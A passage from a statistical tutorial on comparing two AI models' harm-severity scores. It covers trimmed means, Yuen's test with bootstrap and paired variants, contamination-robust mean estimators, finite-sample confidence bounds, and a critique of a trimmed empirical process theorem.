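A bootstrap can replace the t distribution as the source of critical values in Yuen's test. The evaluator first subtracts each model's trimmed mean from its scores, so that the null hypothesis of equal trimmed means holds in the shifted data. The evaluator then resamples the shifted scores from each model separately, with replacement, and recalculates *t_Y*, repeating this a few thousand times. The original *t_Y* is significant at the 5% level if it falls outside the middle 95% of the recalculated values. Mair and Wilcox suggest this version when the amount of trimming is close to zero. A simpler percentile bootstrap resamples the original scores and uses the middle 95% of the recalculated differences between trimmed means as a confidence interval.

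The bootstrap's gain over the plain test seems modest. Cribbie and colleagues tested a related bootstrap that simulates from a fitted normal model instead of resampling scores. With eight groups, it reduced the worst false-positive rate from 9.2% to 8.0%. Resampling also does not guarantee control of error rates. *Pairwise multiple comparison tests when data are nonnormal* (Keselman, Cribbie and Wilcox, 2002) found that one bootstrap method for comparing several groups had substantially inflated error rates when the smaller groups had the larger variances. The method controlled error rates well when group sizes were equal, which is reassuring for evaluations that give every model the same number of prompts.

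A permutation test has a stricter null hypothesis, that the two models have identical score distributions. It pools the 2,000 scores, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of 1,000 and recalculates the gap in trimmed means. If the distributions are identical, every division is equally likely and the false-positive rate is correct at any sample size. But a rejection may reflect a difference in spread or shape rather than in trimmed means. Using *t_Y* instead of the raw gap largely removes this problem in large samples, because *t_Y* allows for unequal variances.

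### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the two sets of scores as independent. In practice both models usually answer the same prompts, so their scores are often correlated. Yuen's test has a paired version for this. The evaluator winsorizes each model's scores separately but keeps them matched by prompt, then calculates a covariance term *d_AB* alongside the two variance terms. With *Y* for the winsorized scores and *h* for the number of scores left per model,

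$$d_{AB}=\frac{\sum_i (Y_{iA}-\bar{Y}_A)(Y_{iB}-\bar{Y}_B)}{h(h-1)},\qquad t=\frac{\bar{X}_{t,A}-\bar{X}_{t,B}}{\sqrt{d_A+d_B-2d_{AB}}}$$

with *h* − 1 degrees of freedom. The tutorial by Mair and Wilcox prints the denominator with *d_AB* added, which is a misprint.

Ignoring the pairing can make the false-positive rate too low or too high. Fradette, Keselman and colleagues (2003), in *Conventional And Robust Paired And Independent-Samples t Tests*, simulated 10 to 80 skewed scores per group with 20% trimming. When the correlation between paired scores was 0.5, the unpaired Yuen test had a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it would miss many real differences. When the correlation was −0.5, the rate was above 10%. The paired version's rate stayed between 2% and 7.3% across all correlations. The paired version also had more power than the ordinary paired t-test, especially for the more skewed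 of the two distributions.

In the running example, pairing helps little when comparing ordinary means, but it can help considerably when comparing trimmed means. Suppose A's 500 nonzero scores all come from prompts on which B scored 2. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference between the trimmed means from 0.049 to 0.021 and changes t from −4.5 to −10.5.

A second way to use the pairs is to subtract first and trim afterwards. For ordinary means the order makes no difference, but for trimmed means it does. Suppose two models answer five prompts, and the evaluator trims one value from each end:

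| Prompt | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Both models have the same five scores, so each has a trimmed mean of 2 and the difference between the trimmed means is 0. The trimmed mean of the differences is −1, because A did better by one point on each of the three prompts that remain after trimming.

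The difference of the trimmed means shows whether the middle of A's scores is less severe than the middle of B's. The extremes it discards can come from different prompts for each model. The trimmed mean of the differences measures how much better or worse A is on the same prompt, leaving out the prompts where the models differ most. To test this second quantity, an evaluator divides it by its standard error, *s_w*/((1 − 2τ)√*n*), where *s_w* now comes from the winsorized differences. A permutation version swaps the two models' scores at random within each prompt. Its null hypothesis is that the labels A and B are interchangeable on every prompt, which implies that the differences are symmetric around zero.

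Trimming the differences has a drawback in a safety evaluation because it removes the prompts where one model failed badly and the other did not, which may be the most informative ones in the test. If both models fail badly on a prompt, the difference is small, so the prompt stays in but the failures cancel out. With the pairing assumed above for the running example, trimming 5% of the differences from each end gives −0.11, half the difference of the trimmed means. Trimming 10% gives zero.

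### Several outputs per prompt

Language models usually give different outputs to the same prompt, so evaluators often collect several per prompt. Because outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, five outputs for each of 1,000 prompts do not give 5,000 independent scores. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error will usually be too small.

Averaging the outputs for each prompt and then applying the paired test to the 1,000 averages solves this, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because the trimming now removes unusual prompts instead of unusual outputs. Suppose a model gives one answer scoring 100 and 24 answers scoring 0 on every prompt. Each prompt averages 4, so trimming 5% of the prompts from each end leaves a mean of 4. Trimming 5% of the individual outputs from each end removes every answer scoring 100 and leaves a mean of 0. An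 evaluator who wants to trim individual outputs can still get a sound standard error from a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, with all their outputs from both models, and repeats the trimming each time.

### Coarse scores and gaps

Yuen's test assumes that the trimmed mean is approximately normal in large samples. This assumption fails if a trimming point falls exactly at a gap in the distribution. Stigler (1973) showed in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* that the resulting inferences can be severely biased. Severity scales with few distinct values have many such gaps.

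The bias can be large for model A, whose scores jump from 2 to 100 at the 1% trimming point. If A's true rate of severe outputs is 1%, about 42% of samples of 1,000 will contain more than ten, and 1% trimming will leave the extra ones in. Each extra one raises the trimmed mean by 0.10. Samples with fewer than ten do not lower it, because the trimming then makes up the ten with twos. On average the estimate is about 0.12 too high, more than half the 0.20 gap between the models. The standard error for 1% trimming in the table above is only 0.045 because the sample happened to contain exactly ten severe outputs. A percentile bootstrap would at least reveal the problem, because many of the resamples would contain more than ten.

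Heavier trimming can also reach a gap between score values. Exactly 40% of B's scores are 0, so after trimming 40% from each end only twos remain. B's winsorized variance is then zero and t is −6.3, whereas trimming one score fewer from each end gives −4.5. Medians are especially prone to such problems. Mair and Wilcox advise against using Yuen's test with 50% trimming because its standard errors become highly inaccurate. For comparing medians when scores are tied, they know of only one method that performs well in simulations, the percentile bootstrap.

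With 5% trimming, the running example is safe. The number of A's outputs that truly belong in the top 5% varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 7. Moving the cut-off by 14 places in the ranked scores, about two standard deviations, leaves the cut-off score at 2 in either direction. An evaluator can check any coarse scale the same way, by repeating the test with slightly more and slightly less trimming.

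If the results change sharply, smooth trimming is an alternative. It reduces the weights gradually, for example from full weight at the 90th percentile to zero at the 95th, instead of cutting them to zero at a single point. Stigler, in *Linear Functions of Order Statistics with Smooth Weight Functions*, proved that such averages are approximately normal in large samples even when scores take only a few distinct values. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) recommends smooth trimming because ordinary trimming can give invalid confidence intervals and tests when data are discrete or have gaps. Smooth weights also make the estimate less sensitive to choosing the trimming fraction after looking at the data. According to *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions*, the effect of that choice shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* with smooth weights, but more slowly, in proportion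 to *n*^−3/4, with an ordinary trimmed mean.

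## Estimating the ordinary mean by trimming only a few outputs

The trimmed means described so far remove a fixed share of the scores, so they estimate the average of the middle of the distribution however many prompts the test contains. Trimming can also estimate the ordinary mean. For this, the evaluator removes only a few scores from each end, and the number removed depends on the confidence level, not the number of prompts. If the evaluator removes five scores from each end, the share removed per end is 0.5% in a test with 1,000 prompts but 0.005% in a test with 100,000. As the test grows, this share shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the ordinary mean.

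Removing a few extremes helps keep one or two enormous values from dominating the estimated mean, but it adds a small bias. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) works out how accurate this estimate is for any given sample size. Let α be the failure probability the evaluator accepts, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. Without contamination, the number of outputs to remove from each end is *k* = ⌈log(4/α)⌉, where log is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up.

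| Confidence | Removed from each end | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 5 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 6 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

At 95% confidence, A still has the higher estimate, as it does with ordinary means. Trimming eight scores from each side reverses the order, but the formula doesn't trim that many until the confidence level is just above 99.6%. An evaluator who wants more certainty has to allow for more freak scores, so the estimate depends on the chosen confidence level even though the mean being estimated is fixed.

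### The guarantee under finite variance

Suppose the scores are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The theorem for this case is a sub-Gaussian guarantee, meaning an error bound that shrinks as fast as it would for normally distributed data, up to constants. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$|\bar{X}_k-\mu|\le C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{n}}$$

where *C* is a fixed number that does not depend on the distribution. The attraction is how slowly the bound grows as α shrinks. For the ordinary mean, finite variance alone gives only Chebyshev's inequality, with a bound of σ/√(*n*α). Going from a 5% to a one-in-a-million chance of failure multiplies Chebyshev's bound by 224 and the trimmed mean's by less than 2.

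The constants matter a great deal at ordinary confidence levels, though. With σ set to A's sample standard deviation of 9.9, the theorem's bound at 95% confidence is about ±12.8, or 41 times the standard error of A's ordinary mean. A bound that wide is useless for a score that averages about 2 and cannot be negative. Chebyshev's inequality gives ±1.40 without trimming, and the trimmed mean's bound becomes smaller than Chebyshev's only once α falls to somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Even ±12.8 may be slightly too narrow, because one term in the published proof appears to be half its standard size.

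This bound is loose more because of the method of proof than because of how the estimator behaves. Under slightly stronger assumptions than finite variance, Oliveira and colleagues also proved a Gaussian approximation theorem, which compares the probability of a large error with the probability under a normal distribution. The ratio of the two is close to 1 in large samples, even for probabilities that shrink almost exponentially with a power of *n*. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits only the difference between the two probabilities, and a limit of 0.01 is useful when the probability is 0.3 but not when it is 0.0001. Because the new theorem controls the ratio, the constant *C* is in effect close to its value for normal data once the sample is large enough, which may take many prompts for scores as skewed as A's.

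### Why removing a few scores is enough

The proof handles the dependence among the kept scores by holding the cut-offs fixed. Given the values of the *k*-th lowest and *k*-th highest scores, the *n* − 2*k* scores between them are independent draws from the original distribution restricted to that interval, so they are also bounded.

Bernstein's inequality applies to averages of independent, bounded scores. If *m* such scores have variance *v* and lie in an interval of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ their average differs from its expected value by at most

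$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\Delta\log(2/\delta)}{3m}$$

The square-root term is what one would expect from normal data. The Δ term accounts for possible extremes, so the proof needs to show that the cut-offs are rarely far apart.

If a single score exceeds some level with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of *n* scores exceed it is at most (*enp*/*k*)^*k*. When *p* = *k*/(*e*²*n*), this bound equals *e*^−*k*, which is at most α/4 if *k* is at least log(4/α). By Chebyshev's inequality, the level with this *p* is within *e*σ√(*n*/*k*) of the mean. The width Δ is therefore at most a constant multiple of σ√(*n*/*k*), and the term in Bernstein's bound that contains Δ is at most a constant multiple of σ√(*k*/*n*).

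The remaining error is bias, because the restricted distribution does not have mean μ. Scores beyond the cut-offs have a total probability of roughly *k*/*n*, and a part of the distribution with probability *p* can contribute at most σ√*p* to the average distance from the mean. The bias is therefore also at most a constant multiple of σ√(*k*/*n*). Removing fewer scores would let Δ grow, while removing more would increase the bias. Choosing *k* near log(1/α) keeps both sources of error comparable to the error for normal data.

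For model A, this argument is far too conservative. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 5, it allows the cut-off to be 38 standard deviations from the mean, or about 380 points, on a scale that ends at 100. Trimming also doesn't narrow the interval, because five of A's ten scores of 100 remain and Δ is still 100.

### When some scores are wrong

In the contamination theorem, an imagined adversary looks at all the scores and replaces up to a share ε of them with any values at all. The evaluator doesn't know which scores are false but must know ε, or at least an upper limit on it. (Whether the mistakes of an LLM judge fit this model is a separate question.) The number to remove from each end becomes

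$$k=\lfloor \varepsilon n\rfloor+\lceil\log(4/\alpha)\rceil$$

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first part is large enough to remove every false score even if the adversary puts them all at one end, and the rest is the allowance for genuine extremes.

The theorem also covers distributions with infinite variance. Write ν_p for the *p*-th root of the average of |*X* − μ|^*p*, so that ν₂ is the standard deviation. Up to constants, the error is at most

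$$\nu_q\left(\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{n}\right)^{1-1/q}+\;\nu_p\,\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$$

for any *q* between 1 and 2 and any *p* above 1 for which these quantities are finite. The term with *n* is sampling error, which more prompts reduce. The term with ε is the damage from false scores, which does not shrink however many prompts the evaluator adds. With finite variance, they are σ√(log(4/α)/*n*) and σ√ε. Bartl, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces*, state a version that holds for many scoring functions at once.

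No estimator can do better than this in general, except in the constants, and model A shows why. Suppose 1% of the scores may be false. Model A's mean is then about 1.98 if its ten scores of 100 are correct, but about 1.00 if all ten are a judge's mistakes on harmless outputs. The recorded scores are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.49 in one of them. The theorem's σ√ε is 0.99 here, almost equal to the distance between the two means.

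*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) finds that contamination causes more error than sampling once the number of prompts exceeds about log(2/α)/ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1% contamination and 95% confidence, that is 369 prompts. The paper also compares the smallest error from contamination that any estimator can guarantee for different kinds of distribution. Ignoring constant factors, and with ε at 1%, this error is 0.1 standard deviations when only the variance is known to be finite, 0.021 for sub-Gaussian distributions and 0.01 for normal ones. The error is larger with heavy tails because false scores are harder to tell apart from genuine extreme scores.

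On a bounded scale, trimming may give little protection against false scores. Ten false scores in a thousand can move an ordinary mean by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which is no worse than σ√ε for A. For B, whose standard deviation is only 0.98, σ√ε is about 0.1, so trimming could limit the error much more. But allowing for false scores means trimming more outputs, which can change the comparison. An ε of just 0.3% raises *k* from 5 to 8, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B. At 1%, *k* is 15, trimming removes all ten severe outputs, and the estimates are 1.00 for A and 1.21 for B.

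Contamination also undermines the usual confidence intervals. *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* (2024) shows that a normal approximation to the error is possible only if the contaminated share falls fast enough as the sample grows. For a single score, the width of an interval based on the normal distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but a fixed share of false scores causes a bias that does not shrink, so the whole interval can eventually miss the true mean. If the variance is finite and nothing more is known about the tail, the approximation requires the expected number of false scores in the sample to fall towards zero.

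### Comparing two models

A guarantee for one model's mean extends to the difference between two models' means. The evaluator computes an error bound for each model that fails with probability at most α/2. Both bounds then hold with probability at least 1 − α, and when they do, the error in the estimated difference is at most their sum. This works whether or not the two models answer the same prompts.

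Comparing the models with 95% confidence requires 97.5% confidence in each model's estimate, which raises *k* from 5 to 6. The estimates are 1.40 for A and 1.20 for B, a difference of about 0.19. The theorem's bound for the difference is more than 14 points, nearly all of it from A. In this example the estimates have the same order as the ordinary means, but the theorem does not guarantee that the order is right.

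### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Trimming is one of several ways to get a sub-Gaussian guarantee for the mean. Another is median-of-means, which divides the scores at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. An extreme score can distort only its own block's average. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that this method, like the trimmed mean, has the best possible rate under contamination when the variance is finite. For sub-Gaussian distributions, it does worse than the trimmed mean. Contamination of a fraction ε of the scores adds an error proportional to ε^(2/3), which is about 0.046 when ε is 1%.

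The number of blocks affects the estimate much as the trimming fraction does. With ten blocks of 100, the median block for A usually contains one severe output, and the estimate is close to 2. But in about one random division out of seven, at least five blocks contain none, and the estimate drops to about 1. The theorem by de Juan and Mazuelas requires at least 369 blocks at 95% confidence, which leaves two scores per block. A and B would then almost certainly both get an estimate of exactly 1, so the method would not distinguish them.

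Olivier Catoni's 2012 estimator keeps every score but reduces the influence of distant ones. It finds the centre θ at which the influences of the scores above and below balance. A score at distance *x* from θ, in suitably scaled units, has an influence of log(1 + *x* + *x*²/2) instead of *x*, so nearby scores count almost fully and the influence of remote ones grows only logarithmically. If A's standard deviation were known to be 9.9, the estimate at 95% confidence would be about 1.92, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.85. This guarantee is far better than the trimmed mean's, and the estimate barely differs from the ordinary mean, but the method requires knowing the standard deviation, or an upper limit on it, before choosing the scaling.

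### Why some limit on the tail is necessary

The bounds for all three estimators depend on the true σ, which an evaluator never knows. Using the sample standard deviation instead removes the guarantee. In 1956 R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no other method can avoid this problem.

Suppose model B, in addition to its usual behaviour, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an output with severity 10,000, on a scale with no upper limit. This rare failure would add 1 to B's true mean, raising it from 1.20 to about 2.20, which is higher than A's. But about 90% of samples of 1,000 outputs would not include the failure, so their results would be the same as before.

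Any test that returns "A is worse on average" 60% of the time when B has no hidden failure must return it at least 54% of the time (90% of 60%) when B does have the failure, and the result is then false. Making the failure rarer and proportionately more severe raises this minimum false-positive rate as close to 60% as one likes. With a one-in-a-million failure of severity 1,000,000, it is already 59.9%. A test whose false-positive rate never exceeds 5% therefore cannot detect a real difference more than 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

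The theorem applies to any set of distributions with three properties, which Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) list in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*: every distribution in the set has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution in the set, and mixing any two of the distributions gives another in the set. The set of all distributions with finite variance has these properties, so the theorem still applies if we assume that the variance is finite but don't limit its size.

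Confidence intervals fail for the same reason. Whatever mean we choose, some distribution has that mean and is almost indistinguishable in a sample from the one we are studying. As Bertanha and Moreira (2016) explain in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, a method that always gives a finite interval therefore cannot guarantee any positive confidence level across the whole set of distributions. They stress that valid inference becomes possible again when researchers restrict that set. For harm scores, the natural restriction is that every score must lie within the scale.

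### Guarantees from a bounded scale

On a scale from 0 to 100, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can add at most 0.01 to the mean. Hoeffding's inequality turns this limit into an interval for the ordinary mean that is valid at any sample size. With *R* for the length of the scale, the interval is

$$\bar{x}\pm R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this is ±4.3 for either model. The width from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on how much the scores vary, so it must be large enough even for a model with half its outputs scored 0 and half scored 100.

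The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance *s*² and includes an allowance for the error in estimating it. In the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, the two-sided interval is

$$\bar{x}\pm\left(\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\log(4/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7R\log(4/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}\right)$$

For model A, the square-root term contributes 0.93 and the rest 1.02, which gives about ±1.95. For model B, the square-root term contributes only 0.09, so the total is ±1.12. The 1.02 is the same for both models because it allows for severe outputs that the sample may have missed.

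| Basis of the 95% interval | What the evaluator must know | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed-mean theorem | Standard deviation | ±12.8 | ±1.3 |
| Hoeffding | Scale | ±4.3 | ±4.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Scale | ±1.95 | ±1.12 |
| Chebyshev | Standard deviation | ±1.40 | ±0.14 |
| Catoni | Standard deviation | ±0.85 | ±0.08 |
| Normal approximation | Nothing, but no guarantee | ±0.61 | ±0.06 |

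With the error probability split between the models, the empirical Bernstein interval for the difference is 0.78 ± 3.5, which includes zero. Welch's interval ran from 0.16 to 1.40, so the conclusion that A is significantly worse relies on the normal approximation. The part of the empirical Bernstein bound that depends on the scale shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so larger tests narrow the interval quickly. With 10,000 prompts per model and the same proportions of scores, the interval would be 0.78 ± 0.58. This excludes zero, so it would show that A is worse without relying on the normal approximation.

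Statisticians have found narrower intervals since 2009. Many of these intervals come from methods that treat each score as the outcome of a bet against a proposed value of the mean, and reject the value if the bettor makes too much money. Jain and colleagues judged the intervals from these methods to be the narrowest available. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives its bets from an idealised normal experiment, and describes a 2005 interval by Norbert Gaffke as the previous best in practice for independent scores.

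### A lower limit without an upper limit

Severity scores cannot fall below zero, even when they have no upper limit, so an unseen output can raise their mean but can hardly lower it. An evaluator can therefore use the data to put a lower limit on average harm, and so establish that a model is harmful on average, without assuming anything about the tail. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the impossibility of a useful upper limit on the mean of non-negative scores without further assumptions. To certify that a model is safe on average, an evaluator needs a limit on how bad an output can be.

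Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved the validity of a strong method for the lower limit. To test whether the mean is at most *m*, calculate

$$p(m)=\min_{0\le t\le 1}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-t+t\,\frac{x_i}{m}\right)^{-1}$$

and reject *m* if *p*(*m*) is no more than α. In betting terms, someone starts with one dollar and stakes a share *t* of their money on every score. Each score *x* multiplies the staked part by *x*/*m*. If the true mean is at most *m*, no fixed *t* makes money on average, so the chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is at most 5%. The formula instead picks the best *t* after seeing the scores, which looks like cheating. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that the result is still a valid p-value for independent scores, and Zhu and Duchi proved it, as did Ming, Shen and Wang in independent work at about the same time.

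For model A, the best stake against a mean of 1.39 is about 2%, which turns one dollar into just over 20. A's true mean is therefore at least 1.39 with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of its tail. The one-sided empirical Bernstein bound is only 0.27, even though it also uses the upper end of the scale.

The same method also gives an upper limit when the scale ends at 100, because 100 minus a severity score is also non-negative. A comparison at 95% confidence requires a one-sided 97.5% limit for each model. A's mean is then at least 1.35 and B's is at most 1.57. These limits overlap by 0.22, so 1,000 prompts per model are not quite enough to show at that confidence that A is worse on average. With 2,000 prompts per model and the same proportions of scores, A's lower limit would be 1.49 and B's upper limit 1.39, which would show that A's ordinary mean is higher without any trimming or normal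 approximation.

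## What the trimmed empirical process guarantees across many scores

Every comparison so far has used one severity score per output, but evaluations often produce many. A judge may rate each answer on twelve categories of harm, and the evaluator may then combine the ratings with several weightings or count the outputs above several thresholds. Each comparison adds a risk of a false finding. If two models behave identically and the twelve ratings are independent, testing each rating at the 5% level will produce at least one false finding 46% of the time.

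The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For twelve comparisons, it raises the critical value from 1.96 standard errors to 2.87. If the severity score in the running example were one of twelve, the interval for the difference in ordinary means would run from −0.12 to 1.68, which includes zero. A's higher mean would remain significant with three comparisons but not with four. The interval for the difference in 5% trimmed means would run from −0.36 to −0.08, which still excludes zero.

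Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the scores are correlated. Ratings for violence and for weapons, for example, tend to rise together. If all twelve ratings were identical, the right critical value would still be 1.96. Finding the right value between 1.96 and 2.87 requires the joint distribution of all twelve errors, which empirical process theory describes.

### Many averages at once

Let *f* be a rule that turns an output *X* into a number, and let 𝓕 be the family of all the rules an evaluator wants to use. Write *P*_n(*f*) for the average of *f* over the *n* outputs in the sample and *P*(*f*) for its true average. The empirical process is the gap between the two, multiplied by √*n* and considered for every *f* in the family:

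$$\mathbb{G}_n(f)=\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(P_n(f)-P(f)\bigr)$$

For a single rule with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes this gap approximately normal. For twelve rules, the gaps are approximately jointly normal, with covariances Cov(*f*(*X*), *g*(*X*)). Weak convergence to a Gaussian process extends this to the whole family, even an infinite one. The largest gap in the family is then distributed approximately like the maximum of the Gaussian process, so one critical value can be used for all the comparisons.

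The classic infinite family has one function *f* for each threshold *t*, equal to 1 if the severity score exceeds *t* and 0 otherwise. The average of *f* is the share of outputs above *t*. With 1,000 prompts, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample shares are within 4.3 percentage points of the true shares at every threshold at once. Model A's sample share above 50 is 1%, so the band at that threshold runs from 0 to 5.3%, while the Wilson interval for that threshold alone ran from 0.5% to 1.8%. The band is wider because it has the same width at every threshold, and that width has to cover thresholds near the middle of the distribution, where sample shares vary most.

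Weak convergence fails if the family is too rich. With flexible enough rules, some *f* will fit the accidents of any sample, and its sample average will be far from its true average however large the test. Bracketing entropy measures richness. A bracket is a pair of functions, one never above the other, and it contains every rule that lies between them. Its width is the square root of the average squared gap between the two functions. Let *N*(δ) be the smallest number of brackets of width δ that together contain the whole family. The bracketing entropy is log *N*(δ), and a standard sufficient condition for weak convergence is

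$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\delta)}\,d\delta<\infty$$

Roughly, the entropy must grow more slowly than 1/δ² as δ shrinks. Threshold rules easily meet this condition. Two threshold rules differ only on outputs that score between their thresholds, so a bracket of width δ can span outputs with a total probability of δ². About 1/δ² brackets are enough, or 100 for a width of 0.1, and the entropy, which is the logarithm of this number, grows very slowly.

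### A trimmed version of the process

The trimmed functional empirical process (TFEP), which appeared in December 2025, applies this theory to trimmed data. It sorts the outputs by one numerical score, discards a fixed share from each end, and averages every *f* over the *n*_τ outputs that remain. Each *f* is a function of that score, so the family can contain thresholds and transformations of one severity score but not twelve separate ratings.

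The proof relies on four conditions:

- the family has finite bracketing entropy after trimming;
- its functions have moments slightly above the second, with a common upper limit (the *p*-th moment is the average of the *p*-th power of the absolute value);
- the discarded tails contribute a negligible amount;
- the sample quantiles at the trimming points differ from the true ones by an amount of order 1/√*n*.

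Under these conditions, the theorem states that the scaled gaps between the sample and true trimmed averages converge weakly to a Gaussian process. The stated covariance of this process at two rules is the covariance of those rules among outputs between the true trimming points.

The two-sample intervals follow from this covariance. Let *S*_A² and *S*_B² be the variances of the kept scores, *n*_A and *n*_B the numbers kept, and *m*_A and *m*_B the averages of the fourth powers of the kept scores' deviations from their mean. The 95% interval for the difference of the trimmed means is

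$$\bar X_{t,A}-\bar X_{t,B}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{S_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{S_B^2}{n_B}}$$

and the interval for the ratio of the trimmed variances, *R* = *S*_A²/*S*_B², is

$$R\pm1.96\,R\sqrt{\frac{m_A/S_A^4-1}{n_A}+\frac{m_B/S_B^4-1}{n_B}}$$

The ratio compares how much two models' scores vary in their ordinary behaviour. In the running example, it is 1.05 with 5% trimmed from each end, but 102 without trimming because of A's ten severe outputs.

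### The missing term

The first of these intervals is Welch's interval computed from the kept scores, which makes the same mistake as running an ordinary t-test on them. The theorem assigns zero influence to every discarded output, so it uses the variance of the kept scores instead of the winsorized variance, which is the correct one here.

The error is in the step where the proof replaces the sample's trimming points with the true ones and treats the effect as negligible compared with 1/√*n*. The gap between the sample's points and the true ones shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so about √*n* outputs lie between them, and each changes the sum by a roughly fixed amount. Dividing by the number of outputs leaves a change of order 1/√*n*, the same order as the sampling error that the theorem is supposed to describe.

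Take 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and trim 20% from each end. The true upper trimming point is 0.84. The number of draws above it averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of 40. In a typical sample, then, about 40 draws with values near 0.84 are on the wrong side of the cut, which moves the average of the 6,000 kept draws by about 0.0056. The theorem's entire standard error is 0.0060. With both ends included, the missing part is 0.0089, and the true standard error is

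$$\sqrt{0.0060^2+0.0089^2}\approx0.0107$$

As with the ordinary t-test, the true standard error is about 1.8 times the stated one, so a nominal 95% interval has only about 73% coverage. The interval for the variance ratio is also too narrow. For normal data with 20% trimming, its true standard error is again about 1.8 times the stated one.

One of the TFEP simulations shows a sign of this. It compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution (mean 3, standard deviation 2) with 10,000 from a standard normal. The untrimmed interval for the difference is 0.087 wide, and the interval with 20% trimming is 0.052 wide. But the ordinary mean is the most precise unbiased estimate of a normal distribution's centre, so a valid trimmed interval cannot be narrower than the untrimmed one. Its correct width is about 0.094.

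The missing term has little effect on coarse data such as the running example, so an evaluator who tried the method on such data would not notice the problem. It could be serious for a fine-grained score, such as a classifier's probability.

The moment and tail conditions are a separate difficulty because they conflict with the method's purpose. The method is meant for distributions with infinite variance, but a bound on moments above the second implies that the variance is finite. The tail condition conflicts with trimming a fixed share. In a Pareto(1, 1.5) distribution, the chance of a value above *x* is *x*^−1.5 for *x* above 1, and the top 5% of values account for 37% of the mean. That 37% does not become negligible as the sample grows.

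### What a corrected theorem gives

With the right covariance, most of the result survives. If *X*ʷ is the score after winsorizing at the true trimming points, then the gaps between the sample trimmed averages and the true ones, multiplied by √*n*, have limiting covariance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X^w),\,g(X^w)\big)}{(1-2\tau)^2}$$

The trimming points must not fall at a gap in the distribution, and the rules must be continuous there. For a plain average of scores, the corrected theorem needs no moment condition because winsorized scores are bounded. It therefore covers distributions with infinite variance, provided the evaluator wants to estimate the trimmed mean.

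The method needs only a small change to handle twelve separate ratings. The evaluator ranks and trims the scores on each rating separately, then uses the covariance between the winsorized scores for each pair of ratings. Because the number of ratings is fixed and finite, joint normality follows from the ordinary central limit theorem, with no bracketing entropy condition.

A bootstrap avoids the covariance formula and finds the common critical value. The evaluator resamples whole prompts, keeping all twelve ratings of both models' outputs together, and trims each resample from scratch. For each rating, the evaluator subtracts the original difference between the trimmed means from the resample's difference, divides by the standard error based on winsorized scores, and takes the absolute value. The evaluator records the largest of the twelve results, and the 95% quantile of these maxima over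 several thousand resamples replaces 1.96 in all twelve intervals. Resampling only the kept scores would repeat the TFEP's mistake, because the trimming points would no longer vary as they do in new samples.

### Narrow intervals around a different number

The narrower intervals in the TFEP simulations are presented as a gain in reliability, but comparing them with the true values, calculated from the distributions' formulas, suggests otherwise. Each row below compares 10,000 draws from each of two distributions. The numbers in brackets are the lower limit and tail exponent for Pareto, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm for lognormal, and the mean and standard deviation for normal.

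| Distributions | True difference in means | Untrimmed interval | True difference in 5% trimmed means | 5% trimmed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto(1, 1.5) and Pareto(1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.14 | 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Pareto(1, 2.5) and Pareto(1, 3) | 0.167 | 0.117 to 0.177 | 0.104 | 0.085 to 0.110 |
| Lognormal(1, 2) and lognormal(1, 1) | 15.6 | 13.0 to 17.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 to 4.4 |
| Normal(3, 2) and normal(0, 1) | 3.00 | 2.96 to 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.96 to 3.04 |

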